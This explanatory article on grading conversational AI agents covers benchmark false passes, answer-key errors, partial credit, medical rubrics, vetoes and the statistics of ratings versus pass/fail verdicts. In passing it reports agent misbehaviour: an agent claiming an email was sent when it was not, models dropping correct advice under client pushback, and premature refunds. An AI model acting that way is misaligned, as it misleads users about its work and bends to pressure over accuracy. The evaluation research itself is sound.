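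*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that the reference solution to another τ²-bench airline task takes the same route, upgrading a basic-economy booking and then changing its flights. An agent that refused to do this would fail for applying the rule too strictly. This solution may be a later correction, since the March 2026 release changed some of the expected actions.

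Other false fails have no such ambiguity. Anthropic's guide also covers CORE-Bench, a test that doesn't involve a customer. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". After the team corrected the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because the harness changed too, not all of the 53-point gain came from correcting false fails. In a benchmark from the research organisation METR, the instructions for some tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost credit and did worse than models that ignored the stated target.

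### Errors in the answer key

A check that compares the final database with a reference is only as good as the reference. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps just 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 have known faults in the grading or the instructions:

- The answer key contains a mistake, such as the wrong passenger details.
- It contradicts the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy says the agent must not cancel.
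- The instructions are ambiguous or incomplete.
- The task involves dates in the past, so the requested action is impossible.

If a flawless agent failed all 24, its success rate would be 52%. The real effect is probably smaller, because an agent can still guess the intended reading of an ambiguous task. An answer key that contradicts the policy causes false passes as well as false failures, because an agent passes only by breaking the policy in the way the key requires.

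Mistakes in the expected changes to the database matter most. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that, on the airline tasks, each additional record-changing action that deviated from the reference reduced the odds of success by up to 92%. A 92% reduction in the odds would lower an 80% chance of passing to about 24%. This result is partly true by definition, because the verdict depends on the final records, and it applies equally when the agent is right and the reference is wrong.

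The maintainers have since corrected many of these faults. With the release of τ³-Bench, Barres and colleagues incorporated fixes from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from contributors including Anthropic, removing incorrect expected actions and ambiguities from the airline, retail and phone-support tasks. Success on their new banking tasks is still determined by the changes to the database, so those verdicts depend just as much on the answer key.

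### A better criterion or a second result

When a verdict is wrong, testers can improve the criterion and still give each conversation a single yes or no. They can also report a second result alongside the verdict, such as how well the agent met the user's needs, but then each conversation no longer has just one binary result.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) improves the criterion for impossible requests. It pairs tasks that the agent should carry out with versions that it should decline or question. When a task involves changing records, the agent passes the second version only if it makes no forbidden change and a judge finds that it refused or asked for clarification. A silent agent would fail both versions, and an agent that always refuses would pass only the second.

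| Case | Better criterion | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent silent on an impossible request | Require a refusal or a question | Could reveal the silence, but the false pass would remain |
| Email reported as sent but stuck | Check whether it went out | A satisfaction score would make the agent look better |
| Alarm set for the wrong time | Check the alarm | No help if it comes from the transcript |
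| Correct program, false explanation | Require both to be correct | Shows which part is wrong |
| Sound advice the client can't follow | Require both, at the cost of hiding the sound advice | Shows both |
| Traveller who wants to postpone | Accept an open choice | Shows the conflict |
| Upgrade used to change a flight | State what the policy is meant to prevent | Separates the passenger's benefit from compliance |
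| Mistake in the answer key | Correct the key | A good score beside a fail may prompt someone to check |

When the original criterion is factually wrong, as with an incorrect answer key, correcting it is better than adding a second score, which would leave the success rate wrong. For the finance conversations, a second result is more useful than a combined criterion. Requiring both good advice and satisfied needs would give Fable 5.1 a success rate of 17% and GPT-6 Luna 13%, but would hide that Fable mostly needs to adapt to its clients, while Luna needs to give better advice.

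A second result can also miss the failure. In one finance conversation, GPT-6 Astra recommended a put option, a contract that protects against a falling price. The client objected without offering new facts, and Astra withdrew the recommendation. Its advice score fell from 64.8% to 53.4% but stayed above the pass mark, and the model received full credit for all three of the client's needs. Of the 17 models whose first answer to that question matched the experts' answer, 16 withdrew it after the challenge.

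The needs check barely detects such retreats. When the client was a confident contrarian, 70% of the conversations in which the assistant lost credit for its final position still passed the check, compared with 66% of those in which it kept that credit. An assistant that retreats to "it depends" can seem responsive and suitably cautious. Deng and colleagues warn that the experts' answer may not be the only valid one. Where their answer is clearly right, graders would catch the failure with a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant abandoned a correct answer without being given a reason.

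## How do partial credit and per-dimension scores work, and what can an average hide?

The Turin trials left one dialogue manager ahead on success and the other ahead on speed. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' own ratings decide how much each should count. Their method gives a dialogue one graded score, made up of task success minus the costs of getting there:

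performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the details the caller and system exchanged match the correct ones. A train enquiry has four details: the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The function N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so a kappa and a count of utterances can go into the same sum.

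Users rate their satisfaction in a survey, and a regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict those ratings from success and costs. Testers can then use the weights to score new dialogues without a survey.

### A small example of PARADISE

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for sixteen callers. Eight use an agent that confirms details explicitly and eight use one that confirms implicitly, as in Turin. The regression drops the number of utterances, which largely duplicates the number of repairs (the two have a correlation of 0.91), and leaves

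performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

| | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Average κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average repair utterances | 27 | 10 |
| N(κ) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| N(repairs) | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The explicit agent gets more details right but scores lower, because these callers dislike repairs more than they value accuracy. With so few callers, the difference could be due to chance. The data are also invented, so they don't settle the Turin comparison. In the real trials, the explicit version spent the smaller share of its turns on corrections.

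Adding success and costs into one score can rank a caller with the wrong journey above a caller with the right one. Of the sixteen callers, one got all four details right after 36 repair utterances and scored about −0.8. Another got only one detail right after 18 repair utterances and scored about −0.6. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed success and costs could be added, and that real data might require a different formula.

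A score near zero means only that a dialogue was average for the group tested. If testers add a very poor agent to the comparison, every other agent's score rises even though none of them has improved.

### Satisfied programmers and wrong answers

PARADISE is still in use. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the dialogue research conference SIGDIAL, applied it to programmers working with GitHub Copilot. The programmers had to decide whether a health-records system met requirements taken from HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Two experts had already worked out the correct answers.

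The programmers rated Copilot's answers about 3.3 out of 4 on average, where 3 meant "agree". Its judgments of whether a requirement was met had an F1 score of 0.38 against the experts' answers, where 1 is perfect. One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot instead cited a file that resets passwords, and the participant chose "Strongly Agree".

The team started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and kept three in the final formula. Longer responses and more turns labelled "given data" predicted lower satisfaction, while more turns in which the assistant took the initiative predicted higher satisfaction. The slides' conclusion that being right did not predict satisfaction is too strong for a regression on 32 dialogues. Task success was the last of 18 predictors to be removed, so a larger study might well have kept it. The "given data" result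 is also hard to interpret because that count had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, so the programmers may simply have disliked long conversations.

The team's warning is still sound: "Do not optimize an agent against this function." An agent trained on it would learn to give short, confident answers, which would make its mistakes more convincing. PARADISE derives its weights from user satisfaction, so it works only as well as users can recognise a good result.

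### Credit for unfinished tasks

Most newer graded scores count what the agent accomplished instead of asking users. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a simulation framework developed at PayPal, give partial credit as follows:

credit = 0.5 × (steps completed / all steps) + 0.5 × (correct fields / all fields)

A partial-credit score can give half its weight to progress through the steps and half to the share of correct fields in the final database, such as an account balance. A task that stops at step 9 of 10 with 4 of 5 fields correct then earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. A strict pass/fail verdict would treat it the same as a task that failed at the first step, but a developer looking for near misses would want to tell them apart.

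But a reader can't tell from a score of 0.85 which field is wrong. Suppose an agent completes all ten steps of a payment with the correct amount, date, currency and reference, but the wrong recipient. It earns 0.90, more than the agent that stopped one step early, although sending money to a stranger is worse than not sending it. A score of 0.5 is even less informative, because the agent could have done half the work correctly, or completed every step and got every field wrong.

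Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, add speed to partial credit. Their framework, TED, divides each task into subgoals, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and an LLM judge decides whether the agent has met each one. Progress p is the share of subgoals met. Progress per turn is

PPT = p(T) / T

where T is the number of turns the agent took to reach its final level of progress. This measure can reveal a difference that final progress misses. On easy airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini's best runs reached an average progress of 0.90 with both an expert and an inexperienced simulated user, but its progress per turn fell from 0.60 with the expert to 0.37 with the novice.

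A middling PPT is also ambiguous. An agent that meets all its subgoals in five turns has a PPT of 0.20. So does an agent that meets one of five subgoals in its first turn and no others, because T includes only the turns up to the last progress.

TED also measures the area under the curve of progress over time, which is larger when the agent makes progress early. In one task, the user wanted to find an upcoming reminder. Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 both had a PPT of 0.20, but Mistral Nemo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Mistral Nemo called its tools immediately and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Acting first does no harm in a lookup task, but in a refund task the same measure would give a higher score to the premature action that Lin and colleagues found in many of their runs.

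Neither TED measure accounts for damage an agent does. Chong and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo a subgoal it has met, so progress never falls. ToolSandbox, one of their two sources of tasks, also defines "minefields", events that must not happen during a conversation, but they left these out. An agent that met every subgoal would score 1 even if it also deleted the user's contacts.

Partial credit is most useful when testers keep the list of subgoals behind it. On one airline task, ten of GPT-4o-mini's twenty runs scored about 0.6 and seven scored about 0.4. This pattern suggested that the agent kept missing the same thing, and the transcripts showed that it was failing to cancel one particular reservation.

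### Points for and against a medical answer

Medical benchmarks often use a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. HealthBench, published in 2025, popularised this method for conversations about health, with criteria written by physicians. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the calculation, each reply's score is

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

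Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which builds on HealthBench, allows values from −10 to +10 and gives "Mentions wrong medication" as an example worth −5.

In an invented rubric for a user who reports chest pain, a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to get emergency care, 6 for explaining possible causes, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language. It loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. The positive points add up to 25.

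| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care and asks about symptoms, but explains little | 10 + 5 | 0.60 |
| Does everything except urge emergency care | 6 + 5 + 4 | 0.60 |
| Does everything, but recommends the dangerous dose | 25 − 10 | 0.60 |

The first reply is terse but safe, and either of the others could kill the user. Each criterion is a clear yes-or-no decision, so this design avoids the vague scales Husain objects to, but adding the points makes the total ambiguous.

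An average also depends on how negative scores are handled. CLR-voyance raises any negative score for a reply to zero. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, applies this floor only to the final average. If one reply scores 1 and another −0.6, their average is 0.2. If the −0.6 is first raised to 0, the average is 0.5, and the second reply lowers the average no more than a useless one would.

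A middling score on a long rubric can also be a good result. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met 10.2 criteria on average. GPT-5.1 graded the eleven language models in the study and judged that they met between 12 and 16. This doesn't prove that the models gave better advice, because the graders differed and long rubrics tend to favour long answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers had 200 to 500.

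ClinConsensus raises the concern that a simple average rewards "scattered partial correctness", in which an answer meets many minor criteria but leaves out a safety check. Its alternative gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria and increasing credit from there. The models scored 18% to 33% with this formula, compared with 40% to 52% on the simple average. Most of that gap comes from the formula, since an answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria gets 50% on the simple average and 29% on the alternative. The threshold doesn't solve the original problem, because all criteria count equally and an answer can reach 10 without the safety check. At least half of the physicians' own answers would also score zero.

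### Three levels in EVA-Bench

In EVA-Bench, a voice-agent test by Bogavelli and colleagues, a judge rates faithfulness, conciseness and progress through the conversation on three levels. The published scores run from 0 to 1, and the pass mark for each of these dimensions is 0.5. For a single conversation, a middling score therefore means fairly clearly that the agent was imperfect but acceptable.

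An average over many conversations hides what the individual scores meant. An average faithfulness of 0.5 could mean that every conversation scored 0.5 and was acceptable, or that half were flawless and the other half failed. The pass rate on that dimension would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Averaging across dimensions hides even more. The table shows the three experience scores for two systems. Timing measures whether the agent replied promptly without interrupting, and its pass mark is 0.8.

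| | Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Conciseness | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Progress | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Average of the three | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Conversations that pass on all three | 0.7% | 27.3% |

Averaging the scores makes the two systems look equally good, even though a well-phrased answer on a phone call is of little use if the caller has already hung up. Bogavelli and colleagues don't publish this average.

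### Good marks elsewhere

These examples have the same weakness as the weighted score in the kettle example. A high score for politeness can offset a missing refund, and a high score for completeness can offset a dangerous dose. An average can therefore hide harmful interventions among the successes. This is arguably worse than a single verdict, which hides them among ordinary failures, because developers read failed conversations more often than good ones.

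AgentWorld's results show how an overall score can hide a weakness on one criterion. Agarwal and colleagues ran 19 simulated support conversations, and a judge rated them on five criteria. The averages were 0.89 for coherence, 0.88 for consistency, 0.82 for relevance, 0.81 for how well messages fitted the assigned persona, and 0.51 for completeness. A conversation passed if its overall score was at least 0.70, and 17 of the 19 did. The overall score appears to be close to a plain average of the five. If so, a conversation averaging 0.88 on the other four criteria could pass with a completeness score of zero.

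The low completeness scores may exaggerate the problem, though. The judge rated every message, and an early message can hardly complete a task, so long conversations probably score lower whatever their outcome. One conversation with an anxious customer used all 15 of its steps to arrange a payment and scored 0.42 for completeness. When the team reran that task 16 times with the same persona and checked the final state, the agent completed the payment every time.

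An average can hide a safety failure even when safety is weighted more heavily. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) scores answers on seven aspects from 0 to 2, with medical safety and numerical accuracy weighted 1.25 times as heavily as the rest. Safety makes up 16.7% of the total, so an answer with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would score 1.67 out of 2. The framework therefore records critical failures separately.

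### Seven scores and a matchmaking subscription

An average can also hide what matters when nobody has done any harm. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality scores correlate with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Consultants there chat with parents looking for a partner for an adult child and try to sell them a subscription, priced from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, and the team compared the ratings with whether the parent paid.

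In a small pilot, ten conversations held by an AI agent scored slightly higher on average than five held by people (2.62 against 2.47), but only people made sales. One AI conversation got the lowest possible mark for pacing and the highest for memory, which gave it an overall score of 2.50, while a human conversation that ended in a sale scored 2.40. The comparison was unfair, however, because the team had picked the human conversations from completed sales.

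The main study therefore used only human consultants. It covered 60 conversations, 25 of which had led to a payment. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations in the company's records led to a sale, so the team deliberately included a larger share of sales in the study.

| Dimension | Weight in the total | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.35 |
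| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | | 0.27 |

Only the first two correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. Pacing means judging when to move towards a sale and when to hold back. When the team controlled for the number of messages, each extra point for pacing was still associated with about three times the odds of a sale.

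The total correlated less strongly with sales than either of its two best dimensions did. Chen and colleagues call this composite dilution, because dimensions with little connection to the outcome weaken the signal from those that matter. With equal weights for all seven dimensions, the correlation was lower still, at 0.23. Weights based on the pilot, with 40% for pacing and nothing for memory, raised it to 0.35. Even this total correlated with sales no more strongly than a single rating of how well the consultant had identified the customer's needs.

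Dilution is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish it. With 60 conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.2, and the team did not test whether the gap between 0.27 and 0.37 could be due to chance. The team attributed much of the problem to memory, but removing memory from the total barely raised the correlation (from 0.29 to 0.30, by a slightly different calculation). Giving pacing more weight helped more. The team also fitted weights to 45 conversations and tested them on the other 15, repeating this four times. The fitted weights beat equal weights in three of the four tests, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.18 for equal weights, but the results varied widely.

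The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The judge read the customer's messages as well as the consultant's, and a parent who already wants to buy makes any consultant's pacing look good. We also do not know whether the same dimensions matter when the seller is an AI agent, since the main study included no AI agents.

A sale is a questionable measure of quality. The consultants routinely hurried parents by claiming scarcity when discussing the price. In half of the successful conversations the team examined closely, trust broke down after the purchase, and 43% of them mentioned a refund. Weights fitted to sales could therefore reward pressure that leaves the customer worse off, just as weights fitted to satisfaction could reward convincing mistakes. The company would need to know which customers were still glad months later that they had bought.

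### Why eBay dropped its "Resolution" score

An overall rating can have the same faults as a calculated average. eBay used an LLM judge called "Resolution" to rate its shopping assistant's replies from 1 to 5 on how fully they satisfied the user's request. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, give three reasons for replacing it. The judge applied the same standard of success to very different requests, its low scores didn't show what had gone wrong, and it sometimes scored long or polished replies higher than accurate ones.

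One user wrote "hey there!" and the assistant answered with a greeting and an offer to help find something. Such replies often got low marks for not completing a task, even though the user hadn't given one.

STARe judges each reply in tiers:

- Critical misses come first. If the reply invents a fact, misunderstands the user, loses the context or breaks a policy, its label is Bad, whatever its other merits.
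- The judge then identifies the kind of request, from about twenty types, and rates the substance as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent by the standard for that type. A question about a late order calls for empathy and a next step, while a one-word query such as "Apple" calls for a clarifying question.
- Only Excellent replies go on to checks of tone, structure and suggested next steps. A fault here lowers the label to Acceptable and no further.

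Style therefore cannot make up for a false claim or cause a correct answer to fail. An "Acceptable" grade can still mean either that the substance was only adequate or that poor presentation lowered the grade of an excellent answer, but a developer can check the tiers to see which.

The evidence that STARe works better than Resolution is limited. Singh and colleagues report that agreement between raters rose by more than 30% on similar cases, but they don't give the underlying figures. In a sample of user feedback, conversations with negative feedback had 1.63 times as many detected errors as those with positive feedback. This suggests that the errors matter to users, but the team warns that few users leave feedback. The framework also took considerable work to build, because product and design staff had to define every type of request and what a good reply to it contains. A company that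 sells something else would have to repeat this work. The judge can also apply the wrong standard to a reply by misidentifying the type of request.

### Vetoes

STARe's first tier is a veto, a rule that lets one serious fault override every other mark. It works like a gate on a verdict, but replies that clear it still get a graded score. *GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark, adds up points and penalties, then sets the total to zero if the reply contains any critical error. Chen and colleagues use a milder form for their sales agents. If the customer refuses three times and the agent keeps selling, the total can't exceed 2.4 out of 5, and after five refusals the limit is 2.0.

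A separate safety check also changed a decision at the matchmaking company. One version of its AI agent had a higher quality score than the other, 2.99 against 2.91, but failed a test that required it to recognise a gentle refusal. The company approved the lower-scoring version.

A veto works only if the judge notices the fault. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) discusses an AI system that reviews patients' records before an anaesthetic. Past treatment with the drug bleomycin can make anaesthesia dangerous. If the system misses a critical risk like this one, the judge limits its score, but if the judge also misses the risk, the score stays high.

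False alarms are also a problem. When critical errors are rare, most vetoes may be mistaken, just as most of the Heidelberg students who failed were competent. If there are few vetoes, testers can have a person review each one, and probably should. A veto also removes distinctions among the replies it fails. Under the GAPS rule, an otherwise excellent answer with one fatal mistake scores the same as nonsense.

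The veto must also apply to the number that people will read. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) rates conversations on six 5-point scales and lists failures that force a score of 1 on the relevant scale. This protects each scale, but averaging a 1 with five 5s would still give 4.3. When a routine conversation gives the agent little chance to show a skill, the benchmark scores that skill 4 by default, which would also raise such an average.

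### Published weights or no total

Publishing the weights lets readers see how much each quality counts. In WHBench, a reply gains 6 points for passing one of the safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting mistake. A well-formatted but dangerous answer might still score well if it collects enough points from the other 21 criteria, so the claim in the benchmark's description that such an answer "cannot score well" is too strong. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the total if the separate scores are also available. This matters for any composite that includes a value judgment, such as the credit for speed in EPM-Q.

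Experts can choose the weights, which then reflect their priorities, or a regression can fit the weights to an outcome, in which case any faults in that outcome affect the weights too. With either method, points earned elsewhere can offset a harmful act unless the penalty for it exceeds everything else the reply could earn.

Testers can also report separate scores without combining them into a total. EVA-Bench reports accuracy and experience separately, and none of the 12 systems it tested passed more than half of its conversations on both. For four of them, no other system did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A bank might choose the most accurate of the four and a restaurant the quickest. Without a total there is no single winner, so a company choosing a system must decide for itself how much each measure matters. If it doesn't do so openly, someone will probably pick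 whichever number suits them.

Even a separate safety score can hide harm if it is an average over conversations. Suppose an agent averages 4.9 out of 5 for safety over 1,000 conversations. It might have scored slightly below 5 in many conversations, or it might have scored 5 in 975 and 1 in 25. Counting the conversations with the lowest score would distinguish the two cases.

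## Are graded scores more sensitive than verdicts, or only noisier?

An average score can hide a dangerous reply, but a success rate also loses information because it counts a conversation that barely passes the same as an excellent one. If a new version of an agent improves every conversation slightly, a graded score can register the change in all of them, while the success rate changes only if some conversations go from fail to pass. Graded scores are therefore more sensitive to real differences in principle, but whether they keep that advantage in practice depends on how reliable the ratings are.

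### The cost of a pass mark

Suppose the quality of an agent's conversations follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a conversation passes if its quality is above a fixed mark. If a new version raises the average quality by a small δ standard deviations, the success rate p rises by about φ(z) × δ, where z is the distance from the average to the pass mark, also in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there.

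How easily testers can detect a change depends on the square of the change divided by the variance of a single result. For a graded score without rating error, this is δ². A verdict has a variance of p × (1 − p), so it keeps the following share of the information:

share kept = φ(z)² / [p × (1 − p)]

If half of the conversations pass, φ(z) is 1/√(2π) and the share is 2/π, or about 64%. Showing the same difference then takes about 1.6 times as many conversations with verdicts as with graded scores.

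| Success rate | Information kept | Conversations needed, relative to a perfect graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 7% | 14 times |

The loss grows with the success rate because fewer conversations are close enough to the pass mark for a small improvement to change their verdict.

Medical statisticians have long objected to dichotomisation, the practice of turning numerical outcomes into yes-or-no ones. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarises a study conducted with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. It covered 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had more participants on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, yet their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results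 were statistically significant. The people who designed them apparently knew they needed larger samples but didn't increase them enough. The comparison is only rough evidence about dichotomisation, since some outcomes really are binary and the two groups of trials probably differ in other ways.

Doctors often reply that they eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision, and a company about to release an agent has to make one too. One commenter on the post answers that a track coach also has to select or reject each runner, but doesn't use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" or "slow".

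Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution exactly. If testers compare the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, the results depend much less on the distribution's shape, and only about 5% of the information is lost when the distribution is normal. A scale with only five levels, placed in the best positions, still keeps about 92% of the information, but raters who use only the top two levels lose much of that advantage.

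### Thirty conversations

Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error, since another set of test conversations would have given a somewhat different success rate. If an agent passes 24 of 30 conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n] = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.14

An 80% pass rate over 30 conversations has a margin of error of about 14 points. A formula that works better for small samples gives a range from 63% to 90%. When two versions are compared on 30 conversations each, the margin of error for the difference is about 20 points, so a rise from 70% to 80% could easily be due to chance.

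Suppose a new version raises the true success rate from 80% to 85%. Testers need about 900 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With a perfect graded score and normally distributed quality, about 410 would be enough. Testers can often reduce both numbers by running the two versions on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

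### Adding rating error

No rater measures quality perfectly. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than rating error. Random rating error makes scores vary more without changing the average difference between versions, so a score with reliability r needs 1/r times as many conversations as an error-free score. In the example above, a score with a reliability of 0.7 would need about 590 conversations per version, still fewer than the 900 needed with perfect verdicts. At a reliability of 0.46, it would need the same 900.

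Verdicts contain errors as well. If half of the conversations pass, the graded score is more sensitive when

reliability of the graded score > 0.64 × reliability of the verdict

A judge that gives the wrong verdict in a random 10% of conversations has a reliability of (1 − 2 × 0.10)², or 0.64. The graded score then needs a reliability of only 0.41 to be as sensitive as the verdicts. Wrong verdicts matter less if they occur only on close calls, because those conversations provide little evidence about the difference between versions.

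| Wrong verdicts | Break-even reliability, errors at random | Break-even reliability, errors on close calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.42 |

These figures can test Husain's claim that 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples than yes-or-no labels. Suppose a rater forms the same impression of a conversation either way, and the scale affects only how finely the rater reports it. Both results then have the same underlying reliability, and the rating needs the smaller sample. By these figures, Husain's claim holds only if the yes-or-no question makes the judgment itself about 1.6 times as reliable.

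Verdicts could be more sensitive than graded scores if a binary choice makes raters think harder, as Husain argues. But when half of the conversations pass, a rating with a reliability above 0.64 is more sensitive than a perfectly reliable verdict. When 90% pass, the rating needs a reliability of only 0.34, provided the scale still separates good conversations from excellent ones. The scale may fail to do so, as in the tests by Kang and colleagues, where nine in ten conversations were rated 8 or higher out of 10.

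The claim that graded scores are only noisier than verdicts is more convincing when quality doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, if all that matters is whether the customer received a refund, a pass/fail verdict loses no information and a rating can only add noise.

A verdict can also be more sensitive when a new version changes how much quality varies but not its average. A commenter on Erik's post gives the example of two groups with the same average, one with twice the standard deviation of the other. If the cut-off is half the smaller standard deviation below the average, 31% of the less variable group and 40% of the more variable group fail. About 440 cases per group would usually be enough to detect this difference in failures, whereas no number of cases would reveal a difference in averages. The difference in failures is the one that matters to a company worried about bad conversations.

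Yes-or-no decisions are also quicker, as Husain points out, so a human rater who can give 1.6 verdicts in the time one rating takes recovers the loss at a 50% success rate. The speed helps less with an LLM judge, because testers still have to pay for the extra conversations.

### How reliable are real ratings?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered tasks such as comparing the meaning of two sentences, judging toxicity and rating answers to open-ended questions. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC is lower if one rater is consistently stricter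 than another.

| Scale | Agreement between average human and average model rating (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but the differences are small, and with 25 items per benchmark some could be due to chance. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tested the range of numbers, not the number of levels. It had no pass/fail scale, so it can't show whether ratings are better than verdicts.

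Its figures on reliability are more useful here. Li and colleagues report the reliability of the average rating from each panel. If k raters have an average with reliability R, the reliability of one rater is

r = R / [k − (k − 1) × R]

The last two columns below use this formula for the ratings on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Task | Panel of six models | One model | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
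| Truthfulness of answers | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, is the closest of these to a test of conversational agents. On it, a rating from a single model has a reliability of only 0.22. By the break-even rule, a pass/fail verdict that was wrong in a random fifth of conversations would be about as informative. A human rating has a reliability of 0.43, so it would be more informative than a verdict that was wrong at random more than about 9% of the time.

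This disagreement supports Husain's doubts about LLM ratings of open-ended conversation, but it may make the ratings look less useful than they are for comparing versions. Part of it comes from some models being stricter than others, which cancels out when the same judge rates both versions. Verdicts from these models might also have been unreliable.

Testers can make weak ratings more reliable by averaging them across several judges. By the same formula, the average rating from three such models would have a reliability of 0.46. Averaging is cheaper than holding twice as many conversations, but it doesn't remove errors that the judges share, such as a preference for long replies.

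The choice of scale can also change a model's judgments. Li and colleagues had each model rate items from the full benchmarks on all three scales and converted the results to a common range. On sentence similarity, the three sets of ratings nearly matched, with an average ICC of about 0.94. On MT-Bench the average was 0.74, and for the small model Mistral 7B it was 0.48. Scores on a 0-to-5 scale and a 0-to-100 scale are not interchangeable, even after conversion.

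### When pass and fail are both reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong. A rater could reasonably pass or fail the unconfirmed flight cancellation in Husain's sample verdict, depending on how much confirmation matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters who consider several answers reasonable have to choose one.

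Take two invented conversations, and assume that raters who accept both answers choose between them at random.

| | Only "pass" is reasonable | Only "fail" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Pass" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Conversation 2 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% |

The forced answers are identical, although 70% of raters would accept a pass for conversation 1 and only 55% for conversation 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the original opinions from the forced answers unless the instructions give raters a definite answer for such cases. A "maybe" option would provide one if raters were told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

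The problem matters most when testers choose a judge. A language model may rate a conversation as borderline, as people do, but give it a "fail" where most people give it a "pass", which makes the model look inaccurate. Another model whose verdicts on borderline conversations match those of most people looks better, even if it judges the clear cases less well.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the usual method of choosing a judge, comparing forced answers, sometimes picked a poor one. On a toxicity task, this method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could mark every reasonable answer, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's consistency with the human decisions was 30% worse. That was the largest loss, and these models are now old, but the ranking of current judges could still depend on how people answered.

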